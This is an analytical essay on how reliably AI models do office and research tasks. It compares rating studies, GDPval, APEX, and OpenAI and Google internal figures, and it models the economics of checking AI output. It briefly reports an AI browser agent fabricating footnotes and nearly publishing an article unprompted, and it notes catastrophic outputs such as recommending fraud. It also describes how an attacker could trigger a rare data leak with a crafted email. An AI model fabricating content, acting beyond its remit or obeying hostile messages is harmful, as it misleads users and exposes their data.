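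Scores run from 1 to 9. An answer that scores 1 to 3 isn't useful, and one that scores 4 to 6 is useful after editing. A manager would accept an answer as it stands if it scores 7 or higher. A 7 means minimally sufficient, an 8 means as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 means better than that. The table shows the success rate at each standard. The middle columns come from the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all 41 models, and the last column is their projection for the leading models.

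| Standard | All tasks | 10-minute tasks | 8-hour tasks | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60.0% | 68% | 57% | 88–97% |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | 58% | 47% | 85–96% |
| Superior (9) | 27.0% | 33% | 25% | 78–91% |

The success rate is 33 percentage points lower under the strictest standard than under the loosest. That gap is three times the gap between ten-minute and eight-hour tasks, and three times the gap between the overall average and the worst of the 22 occupational groups, which is legal work at 49.8%. Two people can therefore agree to forecast an average and still give very different numbers because one means "usable" and the other means "better than a person".

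Ngo forecast that AI would beat any human, but even a score of 9 only means beating the average worker. On ten-minute tasks, the study's models released in 2025 scored a 9 about 36% of the time. That group includes some small models, and the best models at the end of 2025 were no doubt better, but they would have needed a very large lead for the forecast to hold even on average.

The standard has an even larger effect on time horizons. In an earlier version of the study, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the leading models of spring 2024 had a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks if the answer only had to be minimally sufficient. The horizon was nine minutes if the answer had to be as good as an average worker's. At the superior standard, the models fell short of 50% at every task length, so they had no horizon.

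Although 40% of answers failed by scoring below 7, at most a tenth scored below 4, so a worker could fix at least about three-quarters of the failures by editing them. The mean score was 6.9. For a firm that checks every answer, the 40% failure rate makes the results look much worse than they are.

The study can't identify tasks that a model always fails. There were over 12,000 tasks but only about 1,500 ratings per model, so the researchers tested each model on a small part of the collection, and they didn't repeat attempts to see which failures would recur.

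### Why the curve is so flat

The fitted curve for minimally sufficient answers is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(t)

where p is the success rate and t is the task's length in minutes. At ten minutes, log₁₀(t) is 1, so the log-odds are 0.75 and the success rate is 68%. At 100 minutes it is still 62%.

Models are therefore only slightly more reliable on short tasks than on long ones. Extending the curve down to one-minute tasks gives usable output just 74% of the time. On these tasks, an employer can't make a model's work dependable just by splitting jobs into smaller pieces.

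When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same formula to METR's data on software tasks, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep as the slope for their own tasks. Starting from a success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowers the rate to about 34% on METR's slope and to about 53% on the slope for their own tasks. They call METR's pattern a *crashing wave*, because a small improvement takes models from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. They call their own pattern a *rising tide*, because success rates rise at all lengths together.

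Several possible explanations account for little of the difference in slope. METR has many tasks that take only seconds, but its slope is still −0.99 without the shortest ones. The MIT pool contains some old and weak models, such as Llama 2 7B, which lower the overall success rate but don't explain the slope, because nearly all the individual models' curves are flat too. The raters' estimates of task length are rough, and such errors flatten a curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into the MIT slope.

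Disagreement among human graders is a better candidate, since it affects short and long tasks alike. In a different test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If their verdicts were a simple yes or no, and their errors independent, each grader would be right about 82% of the time. With graders that accurate, a true drop of 26 percentage points would appear as a drop of about 17. The drop in the MIT data is about 7, so grader disagreement of this size would explain less than half of the difference between 26 and 7.

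Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the rest. METR's tasks have definite right answers, and one mistake can ruin the result. Many of the MIT tasks are open-ended, and even the long ones ask the model for only a short answer. In one week-long task, a training specialist has to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, but the model describes the programme in at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues say the word limit should hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. That is true if raters compare the answer with a week's work. But they seem at least as likely to judge it as a summary, in which case the "week-long" task is really a short writing task.

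Raters may also be stricter on short tasks simply because mistakes are easier to catch in a restaurant bill than in a leadership programme.

The flat curve is therefore good evidence about written answers to self-contained questions, but much weaker evidence about week-long projects. Ten-minute tasks suffer least from this problem, because a person could write the whole answer in ten minutes. But the study leaves out tasks that involve opening files, using software or talking to other people, so it covers neither Bolin's column filters nor arranging a meeting by email.

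### From halving times to dates

To measure progress, Mertens and colleagues fitted another curve to the leading models of each period:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(t) + 0.411 × y

where y is the model's release date in years since the start of 2023. For ten-minute tasks, this gives 77% for the models of August 2025. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the leading models at Ngo's deadline were still producing something unusable about one time in five.

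The study also reports that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The doubling time is this short because the curve is so flat. Doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement makes up for it. Mertens and colleagues prefer to look at the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task.

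We can use these halving times to estimate dates, though the study doesn't do so. In late 2025, the leading models failed at about 30% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Five halvings would bring that down to just under 1%. At 2.2 to 2.8 years per halving, this would take 11 to 14 years, so the failure rate would reach 1% between 2036 and 2039.

This is too slow even if the study's trend is correct. The halving times apply to the middle of the period studied, when models failed often, and they get shorter as models improve. In the fitted curve, the odds of failure fall by about a third every year. When a model fails half the time, that lowers its failure rate from 50% to 40%. When failures are rare, the odds and the failure rate are almost equal, so the failure rate also falls by about a third a year and halves every 1.7 years. On this curve, the failure rate takes about nine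 years to fall from 30% to 1%, which it reaches in late 2034. This fits the study's rough extrapolation that models will reach near-perfect success at the average-worker standard by 2035.

In the March version, which sounded more cautious, Mertens and colleagues projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 and expected near-perfect success to take several more years. The models' failure rates halved every 2.4 to 3.2 years. The July version has more than three times as many ratings and a somewhat faster trend, but much of the apparent change comes from projecting to 2030 instead of 2029. For the start of 2029, the July curve gives roughly 85% to 94% on tasks of six minutes to five days, which is within the March range.

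The projections could be wrong in either direction. Mertens and colleagues regard them as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. But the newest models they studied date from August 2025, and any acceleration since then would make the projected dates earlier.

Raters who sometimes reject good work could also keep the measured success rate from ever reaching 99%, just as broken tasks would in an automatically marked test. These workers rated only AI answers, so nobody knows how often they would have rejected good work by a colleague.

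A 99% rate would still be an average. The log-odds in the MIT data rise by 0.41 a year, compared with 1 or 2 in the earlier examples of the delay formula. If the spread between kinds of task were the same as in those examples, the hardest of 1,000 kinds would be about 16 years behind the typical one.

### GDPval and comparison with experts

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and property managers. Patwardhan and colleagues have published 220 of the tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. Most tasks come with files, and the model has to produce a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. The average task takes an expert about seven hours and the shortest takes 15 minutes, so none is a ten-minute task.

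Another expert in the same occupation then compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which work was the model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

When the test came out in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Newer tests leave more room for improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, another test of professional work, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

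These scores are the best reason to think that the MIT dates are too late. The share of comparisons lost by the best model fell from 52% to 15% between releases less than nine months apart, which is a halving about every five months rather than every two and a half years.

Some of this speed is probably specific to GDPval. AI companies advertise their scores, so they have a reason to train for the test, and many of the early losses had simple causes. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to inspect its files before submitting them eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Improvements like that can't continue for long, and they don't help with written answers that have no such formatting errors to fix.

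GDPval also differs from the MIT study on task length. Its win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. This supports the suspicion that the flat MIT curve has to do with the 700-word answers, since in GDPval the model had to deliver the whole product.

The GDPval tasks are easier than real work in one respect, because each request includes all the information the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. When a colleague asks for ten minutes of work, the request is often more like the shortened ones.

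### How bad are the losses?

A win rate counts every loss the same, whether the model's report was slightly worse than the expert's or would have caused someone harm. To distinguish these cases, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about half of their ratings, the reviewers judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and judged the model's work better. In the remaining 29% or so, they judged it bad or catastrophic.

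About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. Catastrophic work therefore made up just under 2% of its output. Assuming all its wins were usable, about 82% of its work was fit for use, more than twice its win rate.

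So the same model looks mediocre by its win rate, fairly good by the share of its work that is usable, and alarming by the share that is catastrophic. The last figure may matter most to an employer. Suppose two models each lose 15% of comparisons and an ordinary loss costs $20 to fix (the numbers are invented). If all of the first model's losses are ordinary, they cost an average of $3 a task. If one in 500 of the second model's tasks goes wrong in a way that costs $50,000, those failures alone add an average of $100 a task without changing its win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the money AI could save leave out catastrophic mistakes.

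If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic too, it would produce one catastrophe in about 220 tasks, or about one per run through the published set. But the share may well have changed, and we can't tell from a rising win rate whether it has. Formatting errors are easy to notice and fix, so they may disappear first, which would leave a larger share of serious errors among the remaining losses.

### APEX and partial credit

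Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI, has a test called APEX that uses a checklist instead of an overall verdict. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version with 400 private cases, split equally between investment banking, management consulting, law and primary care medicine. The cases take a professional 2.7 hours on average. An expert writes about 15 criteria for each case, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides which of them an answer meets.

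In one published banking example, the model must calculate what investors would earn from buying a distributor of heating and cooling supplies. One criterion is that it calculates an annual return of 29.79%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. Applying such criteria takes much less personal judgment than deciding whether a manager would be satisfied.

In November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score at 67.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 64.3%. GPT-5 did best in law, with 77.9%, and worst in banking, with 61.3%. The later GPT-5.1 scored lower, with 59.4% overall and 44.3% in banking.

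GPT-5's score of 67% means that its answers met two-thirds of their criteria on average, not that it completed 67% of the cases. If a model met each of 15 criteria 67% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them in only one case in 400. The real figure must be higher, because criteria for the same case tend to be met or missed together, but the share of fully correct answers could still be far below 67%. Partial credit also doesn't measure how serious an omission is. A medical answer that meets 14 of 15 criteria scores 93% even if it omits the patient's allergy.

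APEX gives some idea of how much scores vary around the averages. Bencheck and colleagues ran each case eight times per model, and scores on individual cases ranged from 0% to 100%. Scores from repeated runs of the same case had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the worst of eight runs will typically be 13 points below the model's average for that case. A user who asks once and gets an answer that meets 67% of the criteria could easily have received one that meets 54%.

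## Use at work: which decisions depend on the average and which on the worst case

The same success rate can be high enough for one use of a model and much too low for another, depending on whether someone checks the output. When a person checks every answer, a failure wastes a few minutes, but an unchecked failure can cost more than dozens of successes bring in.

### What OpenAI and Google have measured

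Two AI companies published figures in autumn 2026 on how much technical work models do for their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October coding agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, so even the shorter tasks are at least twelve times as long as Ngo's.

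OpenAI described its method in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It grouped researchers' requests by estimated human time and used an AI system to classify which ones had succeeded. It left out requests with uncertain outcomes, which probably include a disproportionate share of the work that is hard to check. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention, so the November figures for unaided work are more useful here.

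Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the rise since March. The rise overstates the models' improvement if researchers have learned to avoid requests the models can't complete, and understates it if they have started delegating harder tasks.

Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* groups the work more broadly and gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A manager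 who saw only those three numbers wouldn't know that agents succeed at writing serving code only a quarter of the time.

AI writes over 75% of the code at Google DeepMind, Google's research arm, but only 11.9% of code changes in September 2026 involved minimal human intervention, according to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, which takes the numbers from Google's safety report on a new model. For the other 88% or so, a person had to steer the work or contribute to it.

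The 88% includes changes where a programmer added one sentence of guidance as well as changes where she wrote half the code, and she may have steered some that the model could have finished alone, so the figure isn't a failure rate.

Neither company's headline figure covers ten-minute tasks or ordinary office work. Naam's estimates of 80% success at around nine and 16 minutes are for tasks closer to that length, but they also describe work inside AI companies. The evidence from actual workplaces is much more limited for office work.

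Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an informal trial in which a staff writer spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from their job. One task was moving a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website. This takes a person about two hours, mostly in short, dull steps. Claude, working through a browser, couldn't copy all the text at once and read the article screenshot by screenshot instead. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

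Copying a few footnotes probably takes a person less than ten minutes. Epoch published this attempt in February 2026, so the footnotes might well have made a good entry in Wildeford's market in January. But it was only one person's attempt, with ordinary settings, so it doesn't show how often such steps fail.

### Help that a person checks

Suppose the bookkeeper's ten minutes of reconciling cost her firm $6, and checking a finished list takes her two minutes, or $1.20. A correct list is worth $10 to the firm. A wrong list that nobody notices is worth nothing and costs another $100 to untangle. (All these amounts are invented, and running the model is free.)

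If she does the work herself without mistakes, the firm gains $4 a list. If the model does it with success rate p and she checks the result and redoes the failures, the firm gains

10 − 1.20 − 6(1 − p)

dollars. This beats doing the work by hand when p is above 1.20/6, or 20%. In general, a checked model is worth using when its success rate exceeds the cost of checking divided by the cost of doing the task. At the model's actual average of 89%, the firm gains $8.14 a list, about twice as much as before. It makes no difference to this sum that the failures are concentrated in December, because she catches them whenever they occur.

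The same rule explains why OpenAI's researchers might want help that fails more often than it succeeds. If code that would take three hours to write takes half an hour to check, the model has to succeed only 17% of the time, so the 25% success rate on serving code is enough. If checking takes an hour, the threshold is 33%, and 25% is too low. Computing costs raise the threshold further. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October.

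OpenAI's staff evidently find the models useful. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These were hypothetical choices by people who build the product, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, staff would be unlikely to answer this way if the tool were useless whenever it failed.

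The calculation is more sensitive to mistakes in checking. If the bookkeeper misses one wrong list in ten, the gain falls from $8.14 to $7.00. If she misses half of them, it falls to $2.42, and she would do better to reconcile everything herself. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

Halving the number of failures does not necessarily halve the work of fixing them. METR expects that as models need fewer interventions, their failures will become more complex and each will take more human labour to fix. If the bookkeeper has half as many lists to correct but each takes twice as long, she spends the same amount of time on corrections.

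### Leaving the model unattended

Without a check, the firm gains $10 for each correct list and loses $100 for each wrong one:

10p − 100(1 − p)

At 89%, the firm loses $2.10 a list and would be better off not reconciling its accounts, although the same model doubled the firm's gain when somebody checked the results.

Unattended work beats the bookkeeper's own work above a success rate of 94.5%, but that isn't the relevant comparison if she could check the lists instead. Each check costs $1.20. Each failure it catches saves $104, because the firm gets a $10 list and avoids $100 of damage but pays her $6 to redo the work. Checking stops being worthwhile when the failure rate falls below 1.20/104, or about 1.2%. The threshold changes a great deal with the cost of an error:

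| Damage from an unnoticed error | Success rate at which checking stops paying |
|---|---|
| $2 | 80% |
| $100 | 98.8% |
| $10,000 | 99.99% |

METR's figure of 98% or higher reliability for some tasks belongs in the middle of this table. It applies to tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. Many office tasks, such as suggesting titles for a slide, are in the top row and don't need 98% reliability.

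These calculations have to use the success rate for the specific task. Over the bookkeeper's year, the eight months that the model always gets right earn a total of $80. The three it gets right nine times in ten lose an average of $1 each, and December loses $100. The year as a whole loses $23, but without December it would earn $77.

If she knew which months were which, she could leave the eight good ones unchecked, check the three doubtful ones and do December herself. The firm would gain about $109 over the year, compared with $98 from checking everything. The improvement is modest because checking is quick in this example, and it would be much larger for work that takes as long to check as to do. In practice she would have to identify the bad months from experience, since most models' stated confidence is a poor guide to which attempts have failed.

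She could also limit the damage by restricting what the model's account can do. While ChatGPT was garbling the Epoch writer's footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Nothing was published, and the writer stepped in. An account that could save drafts but not publish them would have removed that danger. The footnotes would still have been wrong, but an error in a draft belongs near the top of the table, well above an error in an email sent to subscribers.

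Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, tried to compare risks and benefits across 609 tasks in 27 computer occupations. Six models gave each task two ratings from 0 to 5, one for the time or money an expert would save by using AI, after allowing for checking, and one for the added risk of harm. Human experts verified a subset of the ratings. Across occupations, average benefits ranged from 2.70 to 4.13 and average risks from 1.50 to 4.16. For example, document managers and health informatics specialists had almost the same benefit scores, but their risk scores were 2.69 and 3.58 respectively.

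Models' opinions about the risks of using models are weak evidence for the exact scores. The argument about attackers is stronger and doesn't depend on those ratings. Chawla and colleagues point out that many valuable tasks are limited by a model's worst behavior when somebody manipulates it. If a model leaks customer data in response to one odd email in a million, accidental leaks will be rare. But an attacker who discovers that email will send it on purpose, so the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies. For a model that reads messages from strangers, a better average success rate may not make unattended use any safer.

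### Replacing a whole job

Suppose a job consists of 40 kinds of task, and a forecaster thinks a model has a 95% chance of being able to handle each kind reliably by some date. If the 40 chances are independent, the forecaster should expect the model to handle 38 of the kinds but give it only about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of handling the whole job. For that chance to reach 50%, the chance for each kind would have to be 98.3%.

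The 13% chance of success on all 40 kinds of task is probably too low, because it assumes that they are independent. A model that reads screens badly will struggle with every task that requires reading them, so failures tend to come together, and so do successes. If the model either succeeded on all 40 kinds or failed on all 40, the chance would be 95%. The true chance is somewhere between, and moving the forecast from 13% towards 95% requires an argument that the same few abilities determine success on most of the tasks.

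A job also involves far fewer kinds of task than "any computer task" covers. With the same invented values as before, the delay formula puts the hardest of 40 kinds of task 2.2 or 4.3 years behind the typical one, compared with 3.2 or 6.5 years for the hardest of 1,000. Many jobs could therefore become fully automatable while Ngo's forecast was still false, because models would still fail at some tasks in other jobs.

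On the other hand, people tend to leave tasks out when they list what a job involves. The Epoch writer gave AI roughly even odds of being able to do each of the three tasks by early 2029 or sooner, but didn't expect to lose the job then. This was partly because the three tasks weren't the hardest ones, and partly because new bottlenecks appear once AI takes over the old ones. For example, Epoch's staff write questions before recording podcasts. If AI wrote better questions, the staff would need to get better at understanding them and asking good follow-ups during the recording, which nobody had thought of as a separate task.

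### How the weakest step limits the rest

Economists have a model in which one weak step can spoil everything else. Michael Kremer published it in 1993 as *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, naming it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of the product depends on the qualities of its n steps multiplied together:

value ∝ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a worker does ten steps at 90% quality each, the qualities multiplied together come to 35%. If a model does nine of the steps at 99% and the worker still does the tenth at 90%, the product rises to 82%. If the model also does the tenth step, but at 10%, the product is 9%, so the firm is better off keeping the worker for that step.

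Because the steps' success rates multiply, the human step also becomes more valuable when a model does the others more reliably. Without the model, improving the tenth step from 90% to 99% would have raised the product by 3.5 percentage points. With the model doing the other nine at 99% each, the same improvement adds 8.2 points. A worker whose job is 90% automated may therefore be worth more to the firm than before, at least until a model can do the last step.

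*O-Ring Automation* (Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to AI and adds that a worker's time is fixed, so each task a machine takes over leaves more time for the others. Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four steps and does each at 80%, for a product of 41%. A machine then takes over two of the steps, also at 80%. The worker can now spend four hours on each of the other two and does them at 95%, which raises the product to 58%. Even if the machine manages only 70%, the product is 44%, slightly above the original 41%.

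Whether one task is worth automating depends on which others the firm automates. Firms may automate whole bundles of tasks at once even though the technology improves smoothly, and workers' pay can rise while part of their job disappears. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which count each task separately, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Chawla and colleagues used a weighted average of this kind and call it an optimistic baseline for the same reason.

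The O-ring model fits best when the steps feed into a single result, such as a published article or a set of accounts. Plenty of office work consists of separate tasks, whose combined value is closer to a sum than a product. For example, a botched expense report doesn't spoil a well-arranged meeting.

Time imposes another limit, even when quality is perfect. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a share f of the working time stays human and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes

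1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. With 20% of the time left to people, a tenfold speed-up of the rest makes the job 3.6 times faster, and no speed-up can make it more than five times faster.

It is tempting to put Google's 88% into this formula as f, which would cap the speed-up at 14%. But 88% is a share of code changes, and f is a share of time. If people spent only a fifth of their former time on each of those changes and none on the others, f would be 0.88 × 0.2, or about 18%, and coding could become 5.7 times faster. If coding had taken up 40% of the researchers' time and the rest stayed the same, research as a whole would become about 1.5 times faster. (The fifth and the 40% are invented.)

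Both companies show a gap of this kind between the parts and the whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report behind the 88%, concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research but finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. At OpenAI, the time agents spent working per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. Yet according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is only suggestive, because the periods differ and work agents did in October can't have affected models already released by then.

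OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, with computing power as another constraint.

### Reorganising work around the failures

These limits treat the job as fixed, and firms can change it. The bookkeeper's firm could ask customers to put the invoice number on every instalment, which might make December as easy as any other month. Epoch could write its articles in a format that a program can transfer without going through a browser. Neither change improves the model, but each removes a counterexample from the work that somebody actually needs done. (It would remain a counterexample to Ngo's forecast, which covers tasks whether or not anyone still needs them.)

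The share of working time that still needs people also reflects how people work now. A two-hour meeting that only people can attend counts as two hours of human work, even if half an hour would do.

Firms can also pool the work that a model can't do. Suppose 20 people have the same job, made up of 40 kinds of task. A model handles 38 kinds, which fill 95% of each person's time, and always fails at the other two. None of the 20 jobs can be fully automated, but the remaining work adds up to 20 × 5%, or one full-time job, so the firm might need one person instead of 20.

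That is the extreme case. If somebody has to check the model's work, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing it, the firm needs about five people. It needs more if the two remaining kinds of task depend on knowing a particular client, or if lower costs bring in more business. Even so, no longer needing three-quarters of the staff is a large economic effect, and it can happen with a worst-case performance of 0%.

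Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions so it could work on other improvements. For that to happen, the agents only had to solve enough of the problems that the sessions were no longer a good use of the team's time.

In February 2026, the Epoch writer still described AI's effects on the wider economy as muted, even though GPT-5.2 had matched experts on GDPval. The evidence from AI companies is now more mixed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, credits AI agents with helping to release four Gemini models in seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with his company's October finding unless the effect is very recent. Naam reports that METR estimated Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October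 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of it. If METR is right, models that still fail at some short tasks have already sped up AI research, one of the most demanding kinds of office work.

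## How forecasts of averages and forecasts about every task have scored

Ngo's forecast about ten-minute computer tasks and a forecast of average performance on OSWorld, the test of visual computer use, both ran to the end of 2025. A year earlier, 352 people had predicted the best OSWorld score for that date, with a median of 60%. The best score was 72.6%, higher than most of them expected, but AI still couldn't do every ten-minute computer task.

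The OSWorld forecast comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, every question was optional, and 421 people remained after filtering (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI reports that most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

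| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These four forecasts missed by about ten percentage points on average, and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it.

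Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the four tests and a fifth on machine-learning research, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, so these people knew roughly how uncertain to be about test scores, at least in a single year. Respondents did much worse on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion a year and the result was $30.4 billion.

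Epoch AI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified also contains some evidence about the worst case. 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of the models Epoch has run. Other analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. If all the faulty problems are among the unsolved 13%, 3% to 8% of the problems are sound but had not been solved by any of those models.

### What the OSWorld and ten-minute forecasts can tell us

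The two results show that average performance can beat expectations while a forecast about every task for the same date fails. They don't show that people who make forecasts about every task are worse forecasters, because Ngo was forecasting 2.75 years ahead and the survey's respondents only one. A forecast of a score can also be nearly right, which a yes-or-no forecast can't.

Ngo gave each of his ten forecasts more than 50%. If he meant 51%, he should have expected about five of them to fail. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A failed forecast at 51% scores 0.26, hardly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. At 90% it would have scored 0.81. The Manifold traders, who had the price at 14% in August 2025, scored 0.02. People can therefore forecast well on a question about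 every task, usually by giving it a low probability.

Forecasts of averages can also be far off. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast of a 75% score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. A leading model had 37.2% at that point. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

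Even a single score needs rules about how to measure it. Traders in the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* disagreed about whether results on a revised version of the test should count. According to one trader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original and about 36% on the revision, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Changing the version could therefore move a score by nearly as much as the survey's 12.6-point error.

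The survey also included a forecast about every task, which can't be scored yet. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives 2030 as respondents' median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, and says their accuracy on test scores would "naively" suggest this is on track. That caveat is needed because Epoch AI found that people who expected such AI by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. If both groups can predict averages equally well, their record on averages can't show whose date for every task is right.

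### Forecasts about one named task

Some forecasts, like the pass@k metric, concern best-case performance rather than average performance or performance on every task. For example, a forecast that AI will organise a wedding comes true the first time any model does it, however many attempts failed before.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten forecasts of this type in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In each of five areas she named an easier task, which she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder task, to which she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them early, as of 13 August, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

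| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
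| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count gives weaker support for this. Her probabilities imply that AI would do five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by 13 August if successes came at an even pace. The table has two clear successes, one probable success and one success in spirit. AI is about a third ahead of her forecasts if all four count, and on schedule if the last is left out.

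The result for one of her forecasts of an average is closer to her impression. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. Epoch AI reported a record of 174 in its 11 November newsletter, so the rise was already a third larger than she had forecast. Her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon will be harder to score, because METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

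The birthday party shows why forecasts about a single task are hard to settle. Two AI models helped Cotra with the scoring. One answered that somebody had probably had AI organise a party without publicising it, and the other that nobody had. Cotra leaned towards the second view, but added that an agent might manage it with more preparation and money than anyone would want to spend on a child's party. A success would settle the question, whereas a lack of known successes might only mean that nobody had tried. For a universal forecast, a single failure would settle the question, but a lack of known failures would not.

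Cotra also warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them easier for AI. The Olympiad problem comes with a complete statement and a marking scheme, while the wedding requires negotiating with caterers and finding out what the couple want. Cotra expects agents' poor reliability and judgement to be a serious obstacle there. Fast progress on her list is therefore weak evidence that progress will be fast on vaguely specified office work.

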